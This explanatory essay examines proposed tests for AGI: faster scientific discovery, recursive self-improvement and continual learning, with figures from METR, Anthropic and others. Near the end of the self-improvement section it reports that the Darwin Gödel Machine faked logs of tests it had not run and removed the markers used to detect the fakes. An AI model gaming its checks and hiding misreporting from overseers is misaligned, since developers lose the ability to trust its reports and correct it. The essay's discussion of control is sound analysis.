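The result also depends on whether time spent checking the AI's output is subtracted from the time saved. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46 per cent of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking. If checking has not already been subtracted from the seven hours, and it takes a quarter of them, the multiplier falls to 1.13.

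On the other hand, much of a scientist's week isn't research. Anthropic's study of how researchers use Claude, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), estimates that teaching, reviewing and other such work takes up 63 per cent of researchers' time, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) ("Anthropic's report on 200,000 scientific research sessions"). That leaves about 16.5 hours of research in a 45-hour week. If all seven saved hours came from research, the multiplier would be about 1.7. This is still well short of a quadrupling, which would mean doing 16.5 hours of research in about four.

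Codreanu and his colleagues also found signs of bottlenecks. About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The formula predicts something like this, because when AI speeds up one stage, the others take up a larger share of the total time. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented.

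Anthropic's study also modelled how much research output would grow if scientists everywhere adopted AI, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). With current models, output would roughly double in computing and statistics, but grow by only about 41 per cent in chemistry. If AI did everything except physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in the most computational fields, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40 per cent of researchers' time. The strict formula would cap the increase in those laboratory fields at 2.5-fold, so laboratories in Anthropic's model can probably work around some of their bottlenecks.

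These are scenarios, not forecasts or observations. They come from a company that sells the AI in question, and language models produced most of the study's key measures. They are still useful for judging the test, because even an AI that could do all the thinking in biology might only just quadruple the rate of discovery there.

### Felt speed and measured speed

The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong. The best-known evidence of this comes from software development. It is too old to show how useful AI is now, but it still shows how unreliable self-reports can be.

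*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on established projects, where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and two Claude models of the time (design quoted in Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20 per cent faster (Dubach, 2026).

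METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI now seemed to save time. Tasks took 18 per cent less time for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, but both margins of error included no effect.

METR thinks those numbers are unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Some ran agents while they worked on something else, which made it hard to record how long a task had taken. A trial of this kind needs people who will work without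 AI, and they become harder to find as AI gets better.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning AI models. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. But this is the gain over an earlier model on a single task, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate is based on company data and interviews instead of a trial.

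Expectations are even weaker evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji's study of how academics use ChatGPT, *Science at the Frontier* (2026), reports that 98 per cent of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The figure came from 250 people imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

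### What would somebody have to count?

Even an accurate figure for time saved measures only an input to research. To show that discovery had quadrupled, someone would have to count the results.

Counting papers is the easiest way to measure the speed of research, but probably the worst. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that "publish or perish" and narrow measures of productivity already reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. In Anthropic's data, drafting manuscripts was the most common single task. A fourfold rise in papers might therefore mean only that papers had become easier to write.

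Patents leave out most of mathematics and astronomy, and many protect trivial inventions. Like papers, they appear some time after the work, so an acceleration would show up in them late.

Counting important results comes closest to what Altman seems to have meant, but such results are rare, and scientists can take decades to agree on which ones mattered. There is also no accepted way to compare the importance of a theorem with that of a drug. In mathematics, where AI settled several famous problems in 2026, the number of important results might already have risen fourfold, but that would be little evidence of a similar rise in the rest of science.

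Another approach is to measure what research is meant to improve. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb did this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), comparing the rate of improvement in several areas with the number of researchers working on them. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

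Any measure of AI's speedup depends on the baseline. On those figures, a tool that made every researcher four times as productive would only return discovery per researcher to its level 26 years earlier, which nobody then took as a sign of AGI. The fairer comparison is with how fast science would be moving now without AI, but nobody can observe that because science as a whole has no control group. METR struggled to find even a few dozen developers willing to work without AI.

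AI may also change what scientists choose to study. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences for a study in *Nature* in 2026. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. AI may not have caused all the extra papers, since productive and well-funded scientists may also be quicker to adopt it. The study also found that the range of topics under study shrank by almost 5 per cent, which fits with the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, whose respondents reported a shift towards safer questions.

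The physicist Matthew Schwartz chooses problems to suit the AI. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he built a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude then found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. Choosing problems this way is sensible, but it can increase the number of results much faster than their value.

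### Does faster science show that the AI is general?

Even if someone solved these measurement problems and found that the rate of discovery had quadrupled, the cause might not be AGI. AlphaFold sped up parts of structural biology, but it only predicts the structures of molecules. Computers have sped up nearly every science since the 1950s. If they had quadrupled the rate of discovery by 1995, nobody would conclude that a 1995 workstation was AGI. In Benjamin Jones's model, AI, microscopes and centrifuges are all machines that do some share of the research, so the model doesn't distinguish AGI from other tools.

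A defender of the test can reply that a narrow tool might transform one field, but only a general one could speed up all of them. An anecdote from Fengli Xu, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, supports this. According to Sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, he sometimes asks audiences of researchers whether AlphaFold would help their projects, and few raise their hands. When he offers them a junior PhD student instead, 80 to 90 per cent say yes.

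The bottleneck formula makes the reply stronger. A narrow tool can give every field a small boost, as computers did, by taking over the same share of the work in each. If that share is 10 per cent, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1.11. If bottlenecks are strict, AI would have to affect more than three quarters of the work in every field, including history, chemistry and mathematics, to quadruple the rate of research. It is hard to see how a narrow system could do that. The reply is weaker if bottlenecks are loose, but even half of all research tasks is a very wide range.

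I think the reply succeeds only if the test is stricter than Altman's version. The rise has to occur in every field, because large gains in a few fields could quadruple the worldwide average. Such uneven gains are a real possibility, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI's clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields that already have plenty of well-organised data. The rise also has to come from a single system. Codreanu and colleagues catalogued more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a large enough collection of such tools might speed up every field even if none of them were general.

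Even the stricter test would miss some AGIs. Liang gives the example of an AI that designs a perfect drug in seconds, but the drug's clinical trials still take years. An AGI's owner might also keep it secret, or charge more than most laboratories could pay. The same model could fail the test one year and pass it five years later because laboratories had bought robots.

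## Does AGI have to be able to improve itself?

AI research hardly needs robots because most of its experiments are training runs and tests on computers, which an AI agent can start itself. Physical work therefore slows it less than it slows biology or chemistry. The results can also make the AI better at the next round of research. The self-improvement test makes this loop part of the definition of AGI.

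### Good's argument

The idea is older than the term AGI. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
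4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

I. J. Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is convincing. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that assumes the machines' design ability keeps up with the difficulty of improving them. Each new generation is a better designer, but it also starts from a better machine, which may be harder to improve. If the difficulty grows faster than the ability, progress slows down.

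Good also started from superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human in intellectual ability. He treated self-improvement as something such a machine could do, not as part of what makes a machine intelligent. A version of his argument for AGI has to start from human-level ability. People design AI systems, so a machine that can do all the intellectual work people do can design them too. This seems right, but only a small number of specialists design AI systems. A machine with the abilities of an ordinary person might be no better at improving a language model than an ordinary person is.

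### What counts as self-improvement?

People use the term for at least three arrangements:

- **Assistance:** human researchers use AI to write code, analyse results or suggest ideas, and they direct the work.
- **Supervised automation:** AI plans and runs much of the research, while people set goals, review results and can stop it.
- **A closed loop:** AI designs, trains and tests its successor without people, and the successor does the same.

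In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman called using AI tools to help build better AI systems "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He granted that this wasn't the same as an AI updating its own code autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says no such system exists yet.

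Helping people build better AI is too weak a test for AGI, since engineers have used ordinary computers to design better ones for decades. A closed loop, in which a system improves itself without human help, is a much more demanding standard, and no known system meets it. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about automation that people supervise, so whether AI has passed the self-improvement test depends heavily on how much supervision the test allows.

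### Would each improvement speed up the next?

Whether Good's intelligence explosion happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. A simple model represents this with one number, r. Let A be software efficiency, or how much performance AI gets from a given amount of computing power, and let R be the total research done so far to improve it. If every doubling of R brings r doublings of A, then A is proportional to R^r.

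To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does the research, the research goes twice as fast after each doubling, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

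| r | Each doubling takes | First five doublings (months) | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | About 17 months |
| 1 | As long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the last | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

When r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. Real software would reach some limit first, so r would have to fall. When r is 0.5, AI still improves itself without any help, but progress slows down, so a system could pass the strictest version of the self-improvement test without ever causing an explosion.

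Nobody knows the value of r. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.6 times as long. The range is wide partly because the evidence is indirect. Researchers can measure how much less computing power a task needs than it did a few years ago, but they have to estimate how much research produced the saving.

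The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and better software doesn't increase the number of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple rule in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Under this rule, if computing power stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 1.41 times as fast (the square root of two), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. The loop then speeds up only if r is above 2. At Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2, it slows down, because each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 times in the original model. More efficient software might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would undo some of this effect.

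Much of the dispute is therefore about how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 with data from four AI companies. They found that researchers and computing power substituted easily for each other in one analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for experiments having to grow with the largest models.

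The model also omits data and time. Some skills may depend on data that nobody has collected, and a large training run can take months even if it is cleverly designed.

### Programs that improve AI

Small versions of the self-improvement loop already worked in 2025. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the AI researcher Jeff Clune built with a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is a coding agent that edits its own code. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) describes the procedure. The agent takes a coding benchmark, reads the logs of its own attempts, proposes one change to its own Python code and makes it. The new version then takes the benchmark. Every version that still works goes into an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, and the agent can pick any of them to modify next. This keeps it from getting stuck with a change that helps at first but doesn't lead to further improvements.

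After 80 generations, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On another benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, while the best human-written agent scored 16. However, the machine rewrote only the harness. It couldn't retrain the language model it ran on or change the rules for choosing and testing new versions. A better harness improves a model's results, but probably only up to a point.

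AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to improve programs, including some of the code that trains Gemini. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. One improvement made a piece of Gemini's training code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. This sped up the training of later Gemini models, but it would take 69 savings of that size to halve the training time. People chose the problems, and AlphaEvolve could work only on problems whose solutions could be scored automatically.

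At each release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating these results as gains in real training, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved.

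In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

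Models seem to be weakest at choosing what to do next in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had chosen the wrong next step and asked its models what they would have done, without showing them the outcome. Another Claude model judged the answers and preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude can often improve on a researcher's mistake, but it isn't close to replacing researchers at their best.

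### How much AI research does AI do now?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders had already given estimates of 90 per cent or more, but those included scripts and experimental code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) uses a figure from a securities filing that counts "code contributions", so part of the apparent rise since May may come from the change in what is counted.

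Writing code is only part of research, though. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at METR, helps to explain why. If coding had taken half of an engineer's time, and every line needed a fixed amount of other work, the bottleneck formula would allow the amount of code to double at most. An eightfold rise means engineers now produce more code for each hour of other work, and some of that code may only test ideas they would once have dropped.

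A second figure is meant to cover research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and where the computing power goes. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (a Reuters report from September 2026), Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1 per cent in March, and collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic's own models did the rating, using a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. This is an obvious conflict of interest, and a change in how the models apply the scale could look like progress.

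None of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screens each action before an agent can carry it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000 in total. The 26 per cent figure is therefore evidence of large-scale supervised automation, but it does not show how well the system would do without supervision.

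### Is AI improving faster as a result?

METR tried to answer this by measuring the models instead of the work, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8.

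Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Lorica notes that METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, but thought factors other than AI had probably played the larger role in late 2025.

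Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. By her square-root rule, that takes four to nine times as much research labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas first, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up from internal models.

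The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates of how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Anthropic had suggested that it would take about a 40-fold speed-up, roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing. If Anthropic's conversion is right, a twelvefold speed-up can't explain a doubling. Self-reports are also unreliable, as METR's own trials with software developers showed.

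### The laboratories' thresholds

AI companies have set levels of self-improvement at which they would treat their models as more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines two. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, shown by either a superhuman AI research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Under the policy, OpenAI would then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

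"High" describes assistance. The second criterion for "Critical" doesn't strictly require a closed loop, although "Critical" sounds like one, because a company could progress five times as fast with people still making the important decisions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met when AI capabilities advance, or look likely to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the cause is plausibly AI itself rather than more computing power or other inputs. This is the research-acceleration test applied only to AI research, with the required speedup set at a factor of two.

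In November 2026 Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already has. Both positions fit the evidence, since METR's central figure is 1.9, its margin of error extends above and below two, and its baseline may not be the one in the policy. A separate METR paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The paper also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

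### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's estimate quickly changed some forecasts. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superintelligence.

Their main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. An AI company reaches it when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. All of the update's forecasters now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all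 tasks before 2028.

The calculation starts from METR's doubling and its 80 per cent share for AI, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (Eight-tenths of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They then project several trends forward:

- Extending the recent growth in models' "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
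- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to futures that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Requiring a slower pace in May 2026 as well makes the date later.

These results are less independent than they seem, since most of them use data from one company over about a year, and the group says that METR's report influenced it more than any other source. Under the group's own model, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had a less than 4 per cent chance. The group concludes that the model was wrong, and it may be right, but the surprising result could also mean that the measurement is too high. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80 per cent share, AI's own contribution would be only about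 1.3.

Some evidence points the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic, however, has found that human review of code is becoming a bottleneck. A company could remove this bottleneck by cutting back on review, which would speed up the self-improvement loop but also weaken supervision.

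### Could an AGI be unable to improve itself?

People are the standard example of general intelligence, and no one has redesigned a brain. People learn, teach and build tools, but babies are still born with much the same brains as they were 10,000 years ago. Requiring self-improvement would therefore exclude nearly everyone, as would requiring scientific discovery.

Engineers already know how to improve AI, so a machine that matched the best specialists in every field could do that work too. If AGI has to meet that standard, a separate requirement for self-improvement adds nothing. If AGI only has to match an ordinary person, the requirement is too strict, because most people can't do AI research.

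A general system might also be able to improve itself but be prevented from doing so. A company could deny it access to its own code and to computers for experiments, or a government could forbid such research, as some legislators have proposed. These restrictions would not make the system less intelligent. A fair test would have to measure what it could do with full access, and a cautious company might not want to run it.

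A system might be able to improve itself without being general. Much AI research consists of changing code and checking whether a metric improves. Anthropic argues that big new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A system that was very good at this but bad at law, medicine or conversation could still build better and better AI researchers. The AI Futures Project allows for this possibility by forecasting a superhuman AI researcher separately from AI that beats experts at virtually everything. Anthropic expects an automated AI researcher's skills to transfer to other sciences, but someone would have to test the system in those sciences to find out.

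Self-improvement matters more for its consequences. If r is high enough, each round leaves people less time to find out what has gone wrong. Anthropic worries that the occasional misbehaviour of present models could become more frequent and harder to understand as they build their successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine was a small example in 2025. It sometimes faked the logs of tests it hadn't run, so its developers rewarded it for faking fewer. In some runs, it removed the markers they used to detect the fakes. They caught it because it couldn't alter their record of its code changes. A system in charge of its own development might remove that safeguard.

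*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay for Google DeepMind's new forum for essays on AGI defines AGI by the brain's cognitive capabilities, much as Hassabis does, and separately lists loss of control over future self-improving systems as a risk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds don't require generality. This is sensible, because a narrow system that sped up AI research fivefold would leave people as little time to react as a general one would.

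## Is an assistant that remembers and keeps learning enough?

A model can help build a better successor without getting better itself. Its weights, the parameters it learned in training, normally stay fixed after release. It loses whatever it works out with a user in one conversation unless other software supplies it again later. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) compares today's models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes, photographs and tattoos.

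The memory test can be weak or strong. An assistant passes the weak version if it can recall in April what its user told it in March. To pass the strong version, it has to get better at the work over those weeks, as a new employee would, which requires continual learning.

### Four ways to keep information

Suppose Ruth spends March turning her grandfather's wartime letters into a book with an AI assistant's help. In the first week she tells it that "Uncle Bill" was a neighbour, not a relative. She explains that a letter dated 1942 must be from 1943, because it mentions a baby who wasn't born until then. She also corrects its transcriptions until it can read her grandfather's bad handwriting.

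While the conversation lasts, the context window holds all of this word for word, including the scanned letters and Ruth's corrections. The assistant reads the tenth letter better than the first because it has nine corrected ones to compare it with. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model loses what it has learned this way when the conversation ends, as *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) points out. A month of letters might also be too long for the window.

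The assistant could instead save notes, such as "Bill = neighbour", and search them in later conversations. ChatGPT has kept such notes about its users since 2024. Notes can last for years, and Ruth can read and correct them. But the assistant can use only information that somebody wrote down and that the search finds, and notes go out of date. If Ruth discovers in the third week that Bill was a cousin after all, the file may contain both versions.

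A simpler method is to save the complete record and let the assistant search it. Kumar, writing for the software vendor Hatchery, reports that this matches or beats specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks. One advantage is that nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter.

Summaries do require that guess. When a conversation gets too long, the software can replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. A summary of Ruth's first week might include the date 1943 but leave out the baby. In the fourth week, the assistant might then see "1942" on the letter and change the date back. AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a similar problem with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He writes that after compaction it would often undo an improvement he and the agent had worked hard on, because the summary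 left out the reason for it.

Finally, a company could train the model further on Ruth's corrections, which would change its weights. The model could then read the handwriting without looking anything up or using space in its context window. But training costs more than saving a note, and it can damage the model's other abilities. Ruth also couldn't open the weights and delete a mistake.

By the end of the month, the four methods would probably have kept different things:

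| What the assistant learned in week one | Context window | Saved notes | Summary | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill was a neighbour | Lost with the conversation | Kept, if the search finds it | Probably kept | Unreliable for a single fact |
| Why a letter's date is wrong | Lost with the conversation | Kept, if the note includes the reason | Easily lost | Unreliable for a single fact |
| How to read the handwriting | Lost with the conversation | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Can last |

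Current products mainly use the context window, notes and summaries for memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ChatGPT and Codex keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation and compact it when it grows too long. Updating a model's weights while it works is still mostly a research topic. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as largely static.

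### Remembering a fact and learning a skill

A note can fully record that Bill is a neighbour, but not how to read the grandfather's handwriting. The assistant could note that the grandfather's "n" looks like a "u", and a hundred such rules would help a little. Someone who has read 200 of his letters recognises most words at a glance but couldn't list the rules.

Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of beginners. The teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the instructions to another pupil who has never played. No pupil will learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become. Patel thinks users have no other way to teach language models.

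The comparison to a child with a first saxophone seems too harsh for office work. A language model that reads the notes is more like an experienced temp, who may need little more than good instructions. The assistant could also save the 200 corrected transcriptions themselves and load them into its context window each morning. It would then read the handwriting well without having changed. That works only while the examples fit in the window, and the assistant has to process them again every day.

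### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to give a model a lasting skill is to keep training it, but a neural network uses the same weights for nearly everything it can do. Training on Ruth's letters adjusts the weights only to reduce mistakes on those letters, so it can change weights that the model needs for French or tax law. Researchers call the resulting collapse of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. A company can avoid it by retraining the model on old and new data together, but that is far too expensive to do every night.

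One approach, which dates from 2017, is to slow down changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) treats the problem as a trade-off that a model can learn to manage. The model reads a stream of texts and has to absorb each one into its weights, without going back to earlier texts. After each update it receives a reward that depends on three quantities:

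- u, how much of the new text it has absorbed;
- f, how far its knowledge of the earlier texts has drifted;
- λ, how heavily forgetting counts against it.

The reward rises with u and falls with λf. If λ is zero, the model isn't penalized for losing what it knew before, and if λ is very large, the safest policy is to learn nothing. At values in between, the model learns by trial and error which of its layers to change for each text.

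Behrouz and colleagues built a system inspired by sleep, in which some layers change quickly while the model is "awake" and others change slowly. During "sleep", the model gains new parameters in the slower layers, and its smaller earlier version is used to teach the enlarged one what the fast layers had learned. The model then "dreams" by generating practice material about what it has recently learned and training on it. This is a small self-improvement loop, though people designed the procedure.

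In one experiment, the researchers trained models on 200 passages of text, then asked 974 questions about them from SQuAD, a standard test, without showing the passages again. The original model got 31.9 per cent right, and ordinary further training raised this only to 32.0. The full sleep system scored 46.2, but only 36.2 without dreaming. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model also writes its own training material, had already scored 43.2. The new system is an improvement, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong. Language models have done very well on SQuAD since about 2018 when they can see the passage, so looking facts up still works much better than relying on this kind of training.

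Another of their experiments is closer to learning a skill. Models had to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their earlier training, after learning them one after the other. With in-context learning alone, performance fell most of the way back to its starting level. Ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one language. The version with three stages of consolidation kept nearly all the ability it had shown when it learned each language separately. However, the experiments mostly used small models, and this one covered only two languages, while a new employee has to learn many more things in a year.

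Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), is more optimistic. He and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units, which stops the network from gradually losing its ability to learn. That loss is related to forgetting, but preventing it doesn't guarantee that a large language model would keep its old skills.

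A cruder solution might be good enough. In a reply to Patel's essay, someone who helped write *AI 2027* described how the scenario reaches continual learning. Companies add a round of training on recent work every week, then every day, and later replace this makeshift method with a more elegant one.

### What do memory benchmarks measure?

Most memory benchmarks use the weak version of the memory test. The system receives a long history and then answers questions about it. According to *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), LongMemEval uses histories of about 115,000 tokens, and BEAM uses histories of up to 10 million. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, which also penalises a system for using outdated facts, for example by calling Bill a neighbour after Ruth has found out that he was a cousin.

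*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) criticises benchmarks that supply the whole history in advance, because a perfect score on them wouldn't show that a system had learned to do anything new. Stronger evidence would be an improvement in the system's later behaviour after feedback, with a comparison that rules out other causes.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures how much a system gains from its memory. Its tasks come in sequences, in six areas that include software engineering, forecasting disease outbreaks and strategic games. Each sequence has a hidden structure, such as an opponent's habits, that a system can discover only by experience. Each system goes through the sequence twice, once with its memory intact and once without, and its gain is the difference between the two results, according to a summary in *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026).

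The gain from memory matters because a model can score well without learning from experience, as Asawa (2026) notes in *Beyond Static Intelligence*. Suppose one model scores 70 without memory and 72 with it, while another scores 40 and 55. The second model learned more, even though the first still scores higher.

On this benchmark, keeping earlier work in the context window beat the dedicated memory systems. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to apply what they had learned to later tasks. Kumar's benchmarks mostly test recall, but there too, elaborate memory software did worse than giving a capable model its own records.

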